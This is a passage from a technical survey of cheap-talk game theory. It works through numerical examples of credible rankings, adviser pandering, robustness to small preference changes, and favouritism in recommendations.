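When the payoff is the sum of the valuations, the adviser gets 1 with or without a ranking, so the adviser has no reason to give one. With other payoffs, giving a ranking can make the adviser better or worse off.

Suppose the user will buy at most one tool, and only if its valuation exceeds the user's outside option, which is what the user gets by choosing none of the ranked items. The adviser knows only that the outside option is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the probability of a sale equals the higher of the two valuations. A ranking raises that probability from 1/2 to 2/3. It also raises the user's expected value from 0.625 to 0.722, counting the outside option whenever the user doesn't buy.

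Now suppose two departments must both approve a deal. One will use tool A and the other tool B, and each approves if its own tool's valuation exceeds the same unknown cut-off, again uniform between 0 and 1. The probability of a deal is now the lower of the two valuations. A believed ranking reduces it from 1/2 to 1/3, because it lowers the valuation of the lower-ranked tool and either department can block the deal.

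Chakraborty and Harbaugh's general condition is that the sender's payoff is quasiconvex, meaning that blending two sets of valuations never gives the sender more than the better of the two would. Without a report, the user's valuations are a blend of those the possible messages would produce, because expectations after a message must average out to the expectation before it. Here (1/2, 1/2) is halfway between (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3). In equilibrium every message gives the sender the same payoff, so if the payoff is quasiconvex, the blend can't give more than any of them, and the sender does at least as well by communicating as by saying nothing. A payoff equal to the higher of two valuations is quasiconvex. If the payoff is instead the lower of the two, it is quasiconcave, so the inequality reverses and the sender does best to say nothing.

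This gain doesn't depend on the tools' true qualities, because every adviser gets the same 2/3, even one whose tools are both worthless. In the interval equilibrium for a single tool, by contrast, an adviser with a tool of quality 0.35 would have preferred babbling.

More information can leave receivers worse off when several of them decide together. In one of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's examples, some jurors care about whether the defendant is guilty and others about whether he deserves punishment, and both groups must agree to convict. With uniform distributions, a defence lawyer who credibly says which half of the case is weaker lowers the probability of conviction from 1/4 to 2/9. Each juror's expected payoff falls from 0.063 to 0.056, because each group blocks some convictions that the other wanted.

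A seller can use the same kind of statement about the attributes of one product. Suppose bidders in an auction put different weights on two attributes, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Stressing one attribute raises some bids and lowers others. With uniform weights and qualities, the seller's expected revenue is 0.50 without a report. With a report, it is 0.44 for two bidders, 0.50 for three and 0.53 for four, so the seller gains only if enough bidders like the attribute being stressed. Chakraborty and Harbaugh returned to the idea in *Persuasive Puffery* (2014), where a seller who praises one strength implicitly concedes that the product is weaker elsewhere.

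### The most such a sender can obtain

Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, keep the sender's preferences state-independent but let the receiver face any decision, not only the choice of a valuation. They ask how much the sender can gain.

Their main example is a think tank advising a lawmaker on two reforms. Exactly one is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker adopts a reform if the probability that it is good exceeds 3/4, is indifferent at 3/4, and otherwise keeps the status quo. The think tank's payoff is 2 if the lawmaker adopts reform 2, 1 if the lawmaker adopts reform 1, and 0 under the status quo, whichever reform is good. If the think tank says nothing, it gets 0.

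The think tank can't credibly reveal which reform is good, because it would always name reform 2. But it can make "adopt reform 2" a less reliable message by sending it whenever reform 2 is good and also a third of the time when reform 1 is good. A lawmaker who hears this message believes reform 2 is good with probability exactly 3/4, and adopts that reform half the time. The message is therefore worth 1 to the think tank on average. "Adopt reform 1" is also worth 1, because the lawmaker always follows it. The think tank is indifferent between the two messages, so the strategies form an equilibrium.

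Lipnowski and Ravid prove that this works in general. A sender can obtain a payoff above the no-information one if and only if some way of informing the receiver would guarantee the sender at least that payoff after every message. The sender then makes the messages with higher payoffs less informative until all messages give it the same payoff. Revealing the good reform would guarantee the think tank only 1, so 1 is the most it can get.

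If the think tank could commit to its reporting rule in advance, it could use the same messages and get 5/3, which is 2/3 more than it gets without commitment. The lawmaker would not need to reject "adopt reform 2" half the time, because the rule would keep the think tank from overusing that message.

Lipnowski and Ravid find that when a seller of several similar products wants only to make a sale, the seller's best cheap-talk strategy is to name the best product and say nothing more. In the two-tool example, even commitment would not help, because the average of the higher valuation cannot exceed the average quality of the better tool, which is 2/3, and the ranking already achieves that.

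### When the balance is slightly off

An indifferent adviser has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. The equilibrium holds only if the adviser picks the true message from several with equal payoffs and the user knows that those payoffs are exactly equal.

Diehl and Kuzmics (2014), in *The (non-)robustness of influential cheap talk equilibria* (a journal published it in 2021), remove that knowledge. Let the adviser's payoff be the valuation of A plus $x$ times the valuation of B. The adviser knows $x$, while the user knows only that it lies somewhere between 0.99 and 1.01. Putting A first now pays the adviser more than putting B first by

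$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{x}{3}\right) - \left(\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2x}{3}\right) = \frac{1-x}{3}.$$

An adviser with $x = 0.995$ puts A first even when B is far better, and an adviser with $x = 1.005$ always puts B first. Only an adviser with $x = 1$ is indifferent, and $x = 1$ has probability zero if the user's beliefs about $x$ are spread smoothly over the range. The user would learn something about the adviser's tastes from the ranking, but nothing about the tools.

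A cleverer comparison doesn't help, because the sender is indifferent between any two different responses by the user for at most one value of $x$. Diehl and Kuzmics prove that only babbling equilibria remain, however narrow the range of possible preferences. Their theorem requires that the user put no positive probability on any single payoff function, and that no two payoff functions make the sender indifferent between the same two responses.

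Chakraborty and Harbaugh had found, more reassuringly, that communication survives if the adviser has one of a few possible payoff functions and knows about more dimensions than there are functions, or if one payoff function is very likely. Both results assume that the user assigns positive probability to one exact payoff function, an assumption Diehl and Kuzmics reject. Chakraborty and Harbaugh also showed that the gain from lying shrinks to zero as preferences approach state-independence, and Diehl and Kuzmics accept a version of this. In the example above, the adviser with $x = 0.995$ gains less than 0.002 by lying.

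So the disagreement is about whether advisers act on tiny advantages. A salesperson who is honest by habit probably wouldn't, but then the honesty would come from habit rather than from indifference, as the theory claims. A firm that tests its sales pitch on thousands of customers might well find the advantage and use it.

The problem arises only with senders who don't care about quality. Diehl and Kuzmics analyze a version of Crawford and Sobel's game in which quality lies between −1 and 1, and the sender reports only whether it is above or below zero. With no bias, the receiver responds with 1/2 or −1/2. If the bias could be anything between −0.1 and 0.1, the responses change by less than 0.002. Rankings from advisers with quadratic payoffs are also robust, because those advisers strictly prefer the honest order unless the tools are very close in quality.

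### What a slight concern for the truth preserves

One remedy is to assume that the sender cares a little about something besides the receiver's action. Diehl and Kuzmics first add a small penalty for lying. A message is now a pair of claimed qualities, and the penalty grows as the claim gets further from the truth. Suppose the two messages are "A is 0.75 and B is 0.25" and the reverse. The message with the right order is closer to the truth, so it carries a smaller penalty. Nearly every sender now strictly prefers the honest ranking, and uncertainty about the sender's payoff no longer matters if it is small relative to the penalty. All the equilibria that Chakraborty and Harbaugh built from straight lines survive this way.

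If the adviser who counts A twice also cares slightly about how accurate the user's valuations end up, only two of the infinitely many straight-line equilibria remain. One is the equilibrium worked out earlier. The other is its mirror image, in which the adviser says whether A is more than twice as good as B.

In another of Diehl and Kuzmics's examples, a small concern for the user eliminates all the communication that was possible without it. Without that concern, the adviser cares only about A's valuation. The qualities of A and B are negatively correlated. A slight concern for accuracy would lead the adviser to report whether B is good or bad, but good news about B would lower A's valuation, so the adviser would never give it.

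*Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2023) studies games like the think tank's, with two possible states. The think tank can get any payoff from 0 to 1 in some equilibrium. To get a payoff strictly between 0 and 1, it must sometimes send each message whichever reform is good, and each message must leave the lawmaker 3/4 sure that the recommended reform is the good one. The lawmaker adopts reform 1 with probability $p$ after one message and reform 2 with probability $q$ after the other. If reform 2 is always worth twice as much to the think tank as reform 1, the think tank is indifferent between the two messages when $p = 2q$. But if reform 2 is worth 2 times as much when reform 1 is good and 2.01 times as much when reform 2 is good, indifference in both cases requires both $p = 2q$ and $p = 2.01q$. That is possible only if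 the lawmaker never adopts either reform.

The equilibrium that gives the think tank a payoff of 1 doesn't have this problem. There the think tank needs to be indifferent only when reform 1 is good, since it always recommends reform 2 when reform 2 is good. With the extra 0.01, recommending reform 2 when it is good yields 1.005, against 1 for the alternative, so the think tank strictly prefers it. If reform 2 were instead worth 1.99 when good, this equilibrium would fail too.

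Steg and colleagues prove that, with two states, the sender's best payoff always survives for some range of slightly state-dependent preferences. But no equilibrium that improves on the babbling payoffs survives every small change in preferences. Whether the positive result extends to three or more states is still open, though they found no counterexample.

*Robust Communication* (Barton, 2022) allows any finite number of states and lets the sender's preferences be slightly private. If those preferences are unrelated to the state, persuasion is again impossible. If they depend slightly on the state, Barton links each state to every message the sender uses in it, and an equilibrium can survive for some kind of state-dependence exactly when the links form no loops. The think tank's middling equilibria contain a loop because it sends both messages in both states, while its best equilibrium has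 none because it sends only one message in one of the states.

Whether a given motive helps communication depends on the decision. Barton finds that empathy tends to preserve communication between a broker and an investor choosing how much to trade, but can prevent it between an insurance broker and a customer choosing among policies with increasing levels of cover. In an earlier version, *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, Barton explains a similar failure for a salesperson whose products differ in quality. To be persuaded, the customer must risk a costly mistake, which an empathetic seller won't encourage, and this can leave both sides worse off.

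The receiver may also have private information. According to Steg and colleagues' summary, *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, 2023) finds that the sender's best equilibrium is robust to such information exactly when that equilibrium is uninformative or sometimes reveals a state completely. The think tank's equilibrium is robust because "adopt reform 1" leaves the lawmaker certain of the state.

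### Letting the receiver check one attribute

None of this helps a seller with one product and a buyer who can only choose whether to buy it, because the seller would again send whichever message made a sale most likely. *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) shows that talk can matter even here if the buyer can check one attribute before deciding.

In this model, each of $N$ attributes is good or bad, and the attributes are alike in advance. The seller names the $k$ best attributes without ordering them, breaking ties at random. The buyer checks one of the named attributes and buys only if it is good. The seller's report is a partial ranking with two groups, named and unnamed, and the seller has a direct reason to give it honestly. For example, if $k=1$ and only one of four attributes is good, the product sells if the seller names that attribute and does not sell otherwise. The seller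 is indifferent only between attributes of the same quality.

Ball and Gao illustrate the result with four attributes, where the product's value to the buyer is the number of good ones and every number from 0 to 4 is equally likely. Their formulas give these figures:

| Attributes the seller names | Prices at which the buyer follows the advice | Probability of a sale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1.67 | 80% |
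| 2 | 0.33 to 2.00 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.67 to 2.33 | 60% |

Without advice, the buyer always buys at prices below 1. At prices between 1 and 3, the buyer checks an attribute at random and buys half the time. At a price of 1.5, naming the best attribute raises the probability of a sale from 50% to 80%. The buyer's overall expected gain also rises, but only from 0.75 to 0.80.

The advice must become vaguer as the price rises. A product's best attribute is nearly always good, so checking it tells the buyer little. At a price of 2, the buyer would rather ignore the recommendation and check something else. If the seller names two attributes, the one the buyer checks is less favorable on average, so checking it is more informative. At prices above 2.33, even naming three is too selective, and Ball and Gao prove that no other message would help the seller either. Equilibria of the same form exist when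 the buyer can check several attributes but not all of them.

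## Rankings do not say whether the best option is good enough

Even when a user believes a ranking and so knows which tool is best, they may do better by adopting none of the tools. The adviser usually wants the user to adopt something, so the two can agree on the order of the tools and still disagree about whether the top one is worth adopting. This disagreement gives the adviser a reason to keep the ranking coarse if the tools look alike in advance, and may lead the adviser to misreport which one is best if they look different.

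### How many names to put on the list

Chakraborty and Harbaugh consider a professor who recommends students to an employer, who can hire as many as he likes. The students' qualities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Hiring a student of quality $\theta$ is worth $\theta - 3/5$ to the employer, so he hires anyone whose expected quality is above 3/5. The same hire is worth $\theta$ to the professor, so she wants every student hired.

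If a professor with three students says nothing about them, the employer hires none, because their average quality is only 1/2. If she ranks all three, the employer estimates their qualities at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 and hires only the best one. But if she names the top two without saying which is better, the employer values each at 5/8, the average of 1/2 and 3/4, and hires both.

Naming a top two is a partial ranking, so by Theorem 1 the employer can believe it. But the professor has to fix the length of the list in advance. If she could choose the length freely and the employer hired everyone on the list, she would always name all three.

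The professor's expected payoff is 0.75 from the full ranking and 1.25 from the list of two. The employer's expected gain is 0.15 from the full ranking and 0.05 from the list. An employer never loses from a finer ranking, since he can ignore the extra detail. With quadratic payoffs, the adviser and the user preferred the same kind of report. Here the professor prefers the list and the employer prefers the full ranking, so neither equilibrium can be selected as the one both sides prefer.

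The gap widens with more students. If the professor names $k$ students out of $N$, the expected quality of each is

$$\frac{2N-k+1}{2(N+1)}.$$

With ten students, a full ranking gets four hired, while a list of seven gets all seven hired, at an expected quality of 0.64 each. With a very large number of students, the employer can tell almost exactly who is above 3/5 from a full ranking, and hires 2/5 of the students. A list can get nearly 4/5 of them hired, because students with qualities between 1/5 and 1 average 3/5. About half of the students hired from that list are below the employer's threshold, and the employer gains almost nothing from the professor's advice.

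Chakraborty and Harbaugh suggest that this might explain grade inflation at Ivy League colleges and the practice at some elite business schools of withholding grades from employers. In both cases the school makes its best students hard to distinguish from its merely good ones. The model implies that grades should be more inflated at elite schools and where student quality is rising. If the worst students in the example had a quality of 0.1 instead of 0, employers would accept a list of up to 89% of students instead of 80%. The explanation is a conjecture that fits the model. Chakraborty and Harbaugh don't test it against data on grades, and schools could have other reasons to inflate them.

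A "recommended" list of tools or a stock analyst's "buy" category can work in the same way, although these labels look like absolute claims and could be if the bias is small enough. If a "buy" is part of a partial ranking, it is credible only because the analyst has put other stocks in the "sell" category. A reader of such a list therefore needs to know how many items the adviser left off. By the formula above, two recommended tools have an expected quality of 0.86 each if the adviser chose them from ten, 0.63 if from three, and 0.50 if there were only two.

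A coarse list can also be credible when a full ranking isn't. Suppose the employer interviews the students himself and has a fairly low threshold for hiring. The professor might then rank a weak student above a strong one, expecting the strong student to interview well and get a job anyway. Chakraborty and Harbaugh report that some two-group ranking is still credible if there are enough students.

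All of this assumes that the students look alike before the professor reports. Suppose instead that the employer would be more impressed to hear that Ann is better than Bob than to hear the reverse. If the threshold is high, that report may be the only one that gets anyone hired, and the professor is tempted to make it even if Bob is better. Chakraborty and Harbaugh note that small differences between the students do not create this temptation as long as the same number of students clear the threshold for every order, but larger differences can change that number.

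### Pandering in a small example

*Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models this case. The adviser and the user get the same value from whichever tool the user adopts, so they agree about which tool is best. The user can adopt one tool or take an outside option worth $w$ to the user. Their only conflict is that the adviser gets nothing from the outside option.

In their opening example, tool A is worth 1 or 7 and tool B is worth 4 or 6. Each tool's two values are equally likely, and the values of the two tools are independent. The adviser knows both values. B has a higher average value (5) than A (4).

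Suppose the adviser always names the better tool. A is better exactly when it is worth 7, so a user who hears "A" values it at 7. B is better exactly when A is worth 1, so a user who hears "B" learns A's value but nothing new about B, and still values B at 5. If the outside option is worth 5 or less, the user follows both recommendations and the adviser has no reason to lie.

If the outside option is worth 5.2, the user would accept A and refuse B. An adviser whose tools are worth 1 and 6 would get 1 by naming A and nothing by naming B, so he would name A. He would name A every time, so the user would learn nothing and adopt neither tool.

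Some communication is still possible if the adviser names B less often. Suppose he always names B when the values are 1 and 6, but names A a third of the time when they are 1 and 4. B is now more likely to be worth 6 when he names it, and its expected value rises to exactly 5.2, which makes the user indifferent between B and the outside option. The user accepts B with probability 1/4. At that acceptance rate, the adviser is indifferent when the values are 1 and 4, since naming A gets him 1 for certain and naming B gets him 4 a quarter of the time. When the values are 1 and 6, he strictly prefers to name B. The user still accepts A whenever the adviser names it, because its expected value is then 6.14.

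The adviser sometimes panders by recommending A, which is easier to get accepted, when he knows that B would be better for both him and the person he advises.

As the outside option's value $w$ rises, the adviser has to pander more to keep B acceptable. When the values are 1 and 4, he names A with probability $(2w-10)/(w-4)$. Each false recommendation lowers A's expected value when he names it. At $w = 5.5$, that expected value has fallen to 5.5, the same as the outside option. Above that, the user ignores the adviser and takes the outside option.

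The table shows the user's expected payoff in this example from listening to the adviser and from two alternatives in which the user makes a binding promise. The section on remedies explains these alternatives. The payoffs follow from Che and colleagues' formulas.

| Outside option $w$ | Chance of naming A when A = 1 and B = 4 | User's payoff from advice | Payoff from letting the adviser choose | Payoff from the best promise |
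|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 5.2 | 0.33 | 5.75 | 6.00 | 6.08 |
| 5.4 | 0.57 | 5.57 | 6.00 | 6.15 |
| 5.8 | advice has no influence | 5.80 | 6.00 | 6.30 |
| 6.2 | advice has no influence | 6.20 | 6.00 | 6.45 |

Between 5 and 5.5, a better outside option makes the user worse off. The user's payoff falls from 6 to 5.5 because the adviser chooses the wrong tool more often, while the outside option itself brings no gain. (The user takes it only after hearing "B", when it is worth exactly as much as B.)

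An adviser in this range wouldn't want to commit to honest rankings. With the outside option at 5.2, an honest adviser could get only A accepted and would expect a payoff of 3.5, while a pandering adviser expects 4.125. He would even want a naive user to learn that he panders, because a user who took his recommendations at face value would never accept B.

### Which tool looks better once recommended

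In the general model, tool values vary continuously. Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the probabilities that the user accepts each tool when the adviser recommends it. The adviser weighs a tool's value against its chance of acceptance, so he recommends A when

$$q_A\theta_A > q_B\theta_B.$$

The user accepts a recommendation of tool $i$ with positive probability only if, given how the adviser behaves, $i$ is worth at least as much on average as both the outside option and the other tool $j$:

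$$E[\theta_i \mid q_i\theta_i \ge q_j\theta_j] \;\ge\; \max\big\{\,w,\; E[\theta_j \mid q_i\theta_i \ge q_j\theta_j]\,\big\}.$$

If this inequality is strict, the user always accepts. Any pair of probabilities that meets these conditions for both tools is an equilibrium. The adviser ranks honestly when both probabilities are 1. He panders towards A when $q_A > q_B > 0$, because he then names B only if it is more than $q_A/q_B$ times as good as A.

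The sender panders towards the tool with the higher expected value after an honest recommendation. Che and colleagues call this tool "conditionally better-looking", and it can have the lower average value. In the example, the user learns more about A from hearing that A won than about B from hearing that B won.

Che, Dessein and Kartik (2011), in their slides for *Pandering to Persuade*, illustrate this with two job candidates. The Stanford candidate's quality is uniform between 2 and 3, and the Ohio State candidate's is uniform between 1 and 3, so the Stanford candidate is better on average, at 2.5 against 2. But the Ohio State candidate has an expected quality of 2.67 when he is the better of the two, and the Stanford candidate only 2.56, because beating a Stanford candidate is harder and so implies a higher quality. A department trying to persuade a dean to hire someone would therefore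 pander towards Ohio State, which changes its recommendation only when the Stanford candidate is slightly better. If the pandering was mild, the department would still recommend the Stanford candidate more often, since an honest department would do so three times out of four.

Che and colleagues add a condition that keeps the direction of pandering the same for every outside option. The user's estimate of a recommended tool must not fall when the adviser sets a higher bar for recommending it. This condition can fail. Suppose one tool is equally likely to be worth 3 or 6 and the other, independently, is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4. If the first is better than the second, its expected value is 5. If it is more than twice as good, its expected value is only 4.5, because the second tool must then be worth 1, and the first is worth more than twice that even at 3. Many familiar distributions,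 including the uniform and the exponential, satisfy the condition.

### For which outside options the adviser panders

Under these conditions, with A as the tool that looks better once recommended, Che and colleagues prove that the best equilibrium for both sides depends on the outside option as follows:

- **Up to $w^* = E[\theta_B \mid \theta_B > \theta_A]$**, the adviser ranks honestly and the user accepts either tool.
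- **Between $w^*$ and a higher threshold $w^{**}$**, the adviser panders towards A. The user always accepts A and sometimes accepts B.
- **Above $w^{**}$**, no recommendation has any influence and the user takes the outside option.

For instance, let B's value be uniform between 0 and 1, and A's uniform between 1/3 and 4/3. Honest recommendations would give A an expected value of 0.91 and B one of 0.78. Pandering therefore starts at an outside option of 0.78, and it ends a little above 0.85. In between, the user accepts B with probability

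$$q_B = \frac{1/3}{3w-2}.$$

At $w = 0.80$ this is 0.83, so the adviser recommends B only if it is at least 20% better than A. At $w = 0.85$ it is 0.61, so B has to be at least about 65% better.

Che, Dessein and Kartik (2011), in *Online Appendices for Pandering to Persuade*, calculate the user's loss when the values are exponentially distributed. The loss grows with the square of the distance between the outside option and $w^*$, so the user loses very little when the outside option is just above $w^*$. The three ranges also exist with more than two tools if a stricter version of the ordering condition holds, but the equilibrium with the most acceptance may no longer be the best one for the user.

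If the adviser doesn't know what the outside option is worth to the user, the range in which he ranks honestly disappears. When B is only slightly better than A, he loses almost nothing by naming A, and doing so raises the chance that the user accepts. So he always panders to some degree. The user would like to convince him that her outside option is poor, but she would say so whatever it was worth.

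A stronger rival makes a recommendation more persuasive. In the uniform example, $w^*$ rises if A's whole range moves up, even though B's range hasn't changed, because B now has to beat a better tool. A department can more easily persuade a dean to accept the Ohio State candidate when the rival is from Stanford than when the rival is from a weaker school. For the same reason, the adviser never gains by hiding a tool. If two tools' values are each uniform between 0 and 1 and the outside option is worth 0.6, the user would refuse either tool on its own, because its expected value is 0.5, but would accept the better of the two, because its expected value is 0.67.

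### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is for the user to let the adviser choose. The adviser then picks the better tool every time, since nobody can refuse it. Che and colleagues prove that the user prefers this to advice whenever the adviser would pander. A user who accepts B only some of the time must be indifferent between B and the outside option, so accepting every recommendation would give her the same payoff if the adviser kept pandering. But he stops pandering when she is bound to accept everything, so she is better off.

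In the first example, delegation is worth 6 to the user, which beats advice whenever her outside option is worth between 5 and 6. If the outside option is worth more than 6, she should take it without consulting anyone. But delegation requires her to keep a promise to accept the adviser's choice, which can be difficult. Suppose her outside option is worth 5.2 and she hears an honest "B". She knows that B is worth 5 on average, so she would like to back out. If the adviser expects her to back out, he will pander again. Che and colleagues see this as a possible reason for unconditional budgets and for investment funds that lock in their investors' money.

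A user who can make more elaborate promises can do better still. In the example, she promises to accept A always and B a quarter of the time. These are the same probabilities as in the pandering equilibrium, but she no longer needs the adviser to pander in order to be willing to accept B, so he can name the better tool every time. Her payoff is $4.125 + 0.375w$, which is 6.08 at an outside option of 5.2. (The paper gives the payoff as 6.6, but it reaches that figure only when the outside option is also worth 6.6, at which point the promise stops being useful.)

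The adviser is completely honest in this example because each tool has only two possible values. With continuous values, any difference between the acceptance probabilities makes the adviser pander at least a little. Che and colleagues show that the user's best promise then still leaves some pandering, but less than plain advice does. Suppose the user starts by accepting everything and then refuses B slightly more often. She gains because the outside option is worth more on average than the B she refuses, and at first the adviser misreports only when the two tools are almost equally good. Under a mild technical condition, no scheme without payments does better than the best promise. The user can carry out such a promise by handing the decision to an intermediary, such as a supervisor, who values the outside option more than the adviser does but less than she does.

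Another remedy is for the user to give up her outside option, which amounts to delegating the choice to the adviser. She might even pay to do so. If she has to spend money to develop an outside option before hearing the advice, she should either spend nothing and follow the adviser, or make the option so good that she never needs him.

She might also avoid learning how the tools differ. Suppose two tools look identical in advance, and a public review would reveal which is likely to be better but nothing about how the better one compares with the outside option. Che and colleagues prove that this review can never help the user and can hurt her, because the adviser would have told her honestly which tool was better, and the review gives him a reason to pander. However, a test that shows how good the better tool is likely to be, without making either tool look better than the other, can only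 help. In practice, the user may find it hard to avoid learning how the tools differ. If the adviser can prove some facts about them, there is an equilibrium in which he discloses all of those facts before making his recommendation, and the tools then look different even if she didn't seek the information.

Keeping more options open can hurt the user too. Suppose she could adopt both tools, and A is good enough that she would take it even if the adviser ranked it second. If B's average value is below the outside option, the adviser loses his credibility because he wants both adopted, and the user takes only A. She can get an honest recommendation by committing to adopt only one tool. Che and colleagues suggest that this may be why universities give departments a fixed number of hiring slots.

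Delegation works so well in this model because the adviser and the user place the same value on each tool. If the adviser earns more from one tool than from another, a user who lets him choose also accepts that preference. When two tools look alike to the user but one earns the adviser a higher margin, his recommendation of that tool is less credible, so he has to hold back from recommending it and pander towards the other. This pandering offsets his bias and helps the user, who does better by keeping the right to refuse than by delegating.

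## When the sender has a favourite

Theorem 1 shows that a user can believe a ranking if the adviser is equally biased towards every item. But many advisers have a favourite, an item whose success is worth more to them than the success of the others. For example, a shop may earn more on its own brand, and a stock analyst's bank may do business with one of the companies the analyst rates.

The user can sometimes avoid the problem by asking only for comparisons that the sender's favouritism doesn't affect. Chakraborty and Harbaugh note that a professor who favours students from one field can still credibly rank the students within each field. Similarly, an adviser who makes one of five tools can credibly rank the other four. But a user who wants to know whether the adviser's own tool is better than a rival's has to allow for the adviser's interest in the answer.

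### When the user knows the bias

A is the favourite and B is the rival. Their qualities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the payoffs are quadratic, but the adviser's bias is now 0.1 higher for A than for B, so if the two tools are equally good, the adviser wants the user to value A 0.1 above B.

A plain honest ranking is no longer an equilibrium. If the user believed it, the adviser would put A first even when B was better by 0.05. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that there is instead an equilibrium in which the adviser puts B first only if it beats A by more than some margin $m$. The user knows this rule, so when B is ranked first, the user values A at $(1-m)/3$ and B at $(2+m)/3$. The two valuations add up to 1 whichever option is ranked first. The adviser can therefore change only the difference between them, and picks the order that brings it closer to the adviser's ideal.

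An adviser exactly at the margin must be indifferent between the two orders, which requires

$$\frac{m\,(1+3m-m^2)}{3\,(1+2m-m^2)} = b_A - b_B.$$

For a gap of 0.1, the margin is about 0.255. The user values A at 0.597 and B at 0.403 if A comes first, and A at 0.248 and B at 0.752 if B comes first. A's lead over B is therefore either 0.193 or −0.503, and the halfway point is −0.155. When B is better by 0.255, the adviser wants A's lead to be −0.255 + 0.1 = −0.155, which is that halfway point.

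The margin is two and a half times the gap because the user's discounting makes the adviser bias the ranking further. If the user took the ranking at face value, the adviser would use a margin of 0.10. A user who expected that margin would infer from "B is first" that B was much better, and an adviser whose B was only slightly better would not want to say that. The adviser would then raise the margin to 0.16, the user would adjust again, and the margin would rise to 0.20. In the single-item game, these adjustments continue until the user ignores the reports. Here each step is smaller than the last, and the margin settles at 0.255.

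The table gives the equilibrium for several gaps. All the figures follow from the equation above.

| Bias gap | Margin by which B must be better | How often A comes first | Value of A when first | Value of B when first | User's expected squared error per tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.056 |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 63% | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.057 |
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 72% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.059 |
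| 0.20 | 0.47 | 86% | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.066 |
| 0.30 | 0.67 | 94% | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.074 |
| 0.40 | 0.84 | 99% | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.081 |

As the gap between the adviser's two biases grows, praise for the favourite becomes less informative and praise for the rival more so. At a gap of 0.1 the user loses little, since the error rises only from 0.056 to 0.059. Only the gap matters here, so an adviser with biases of 5.1 and 5.0 ranks the tools exactly as one with biases of 0.1 and 0 does.

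This form of equilibrium ends at a gap of 1/2. Just below that, the adviser puts B first only when A is worthless and B is perfect, and the user then values A at 0 and B at 1. Otherwise the user values both tools at about 1/2. A's lead is therefore either −1 or 0. At a gap of 1/2, an adviser with a worthless A and a perfect B would ideally want a lead of −1/2, halfway between the two. With a larger gap, the adviser would put A first even in that case.

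Other comparisons can remain credible beyond that point. Chakraborty and Harbaugh give an example with a bias of 1 on A and 1/4 on B, where the adviser in effect says whether B's quality exceeds 0.16 plus 0.11 times A's. If it does, the user values A at 0.49 and B at 0.61. If not, the user values A at 0.54 and B at 0.11. A bias of 1/4 is just enough to stop the adviser from saying anything credible about B alone. But the adviser is so eager to promote A that a small drop in the user's estimate of A can offset a large rise in the estimate of B, which makes the praise for B credible.

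### When the adviser cares more about one item

An adviser may be equally biased on both tools but give one more weight. Suppose the adviser weights the squared losses on A and B by $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$. Chakraborty and Harbaugh find that when the bias on both tools is 1, an influential equilibrium exists if $\lambda_A/\lambda_B$ is between 3/5 and 5/3. When the bias is 1/2, the ratio can be between 1/3 and 3.

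The same extreme adviser, with a worthless A and a perfect B, accounts for both limits. This adviser prefers valuations of 0 and 1 to valuations of 1/2 each if

$$\lambda_A b_A - \lambda_B b_B < \frac{\lambda_A+\lambda_B}{4}.$$

With equal weights, this gives the maximum gap of 1/2. With equal biases, it becomes $\lambda_B/\lambda_A > (4b-1)/(4b+1)$. This lower bound is 3/5 at $b = 1$ and 1/3 at $b = 1/2$. It approaches 1 as the bias grows, so a strongly biased adviser can credibly compare only tools that matter almost equally to them.

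A seller on straight commission faces no such limit. Chakraborty and Harbaugh proved that, for such a seller, some comparison is credible whatever the weights. If B's weight is $\lambda$ times A's, one such comparison is whether B lies above the line through (1/2, 1/2) with slope $\sqrt{3+1/\lambda^2} - 1/\lambda$.

If the seller cares almost only about A, the slope is close to zero and the seller in effect says whether B is above or below average. The user learns almost nothing about A, but the error on B falls to 0.021, from 0.056 under an even-handed ranking. The user can therefore learn more about B as the commission becomes more one-sided.

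The adviser on a success fee, who earns a tool's quality times its valuation, falls between these cases. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that with two tools this adviser can also make some credible comparison at any weights, but the comparison conveys little if the weights are very unequal. For instance, if the fee on A is twice the fee on B, the adviser puts B first only if B is more than about 5.2 times as good, so A comes first about 90% of the time.

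### Finding two items that are similar enough

Chakraborty and Harbaugh's third theorem covers small differences more generally. It starts from almost any game in which two items are alike in advance and both players' payoffs are smooth and strictly supermodular. If the biases, weights or quality distributions then change slightly, an influential comparison still exists. It stays close to the original ranking, and the adviser uses the two messages about equally often.

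The fourth theorem extends this to large differences, provided the user cares about enough independent items. The possible payoffs and distributions must come from a bounded range (more exactly, a compact set), so that a long enough list must contain two items similar enough to compare. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's example, a liberal and a conservative disagree about every issue. With enough issues, their disagreement must be nearly the same on some pair, and one can credibly tell the other how that pair compares.

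For an adviser with a bias of 1 on every tool, they calculate how many tools guarantee that at least one pair can be compared. Two tools can be compared if the smaller weight is more than 3/5 of the larger. Suppose six tools have weights between 0.1 and 1, listed from largest to smallest. If no neighbouring pair met this condition, each weight would be at most 3/5 of the one before it, and the last would be at most 0.078. That is below the minimum of 0.1, so at least one pair must be comparable. Without a minimum weight, the argument fails because the weights could keep falling by 40% or more from each tool to the next.

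The theorem guarantees a credible comparison between some pair, which may not include the favourite. A user choosing between the adviser's own product and its closest rival gets no help from learning how two minor tools compare.

### Levy and Razin's objection

In their 2004 working paper *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Levy and Razin reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They prove that when the conflict between sender and receiver is large enough, influential equilibria are "non-generic". Such equilibria exist only for exact combinations of weights, biases and distribution, and a slight change to any of these can destroy them.

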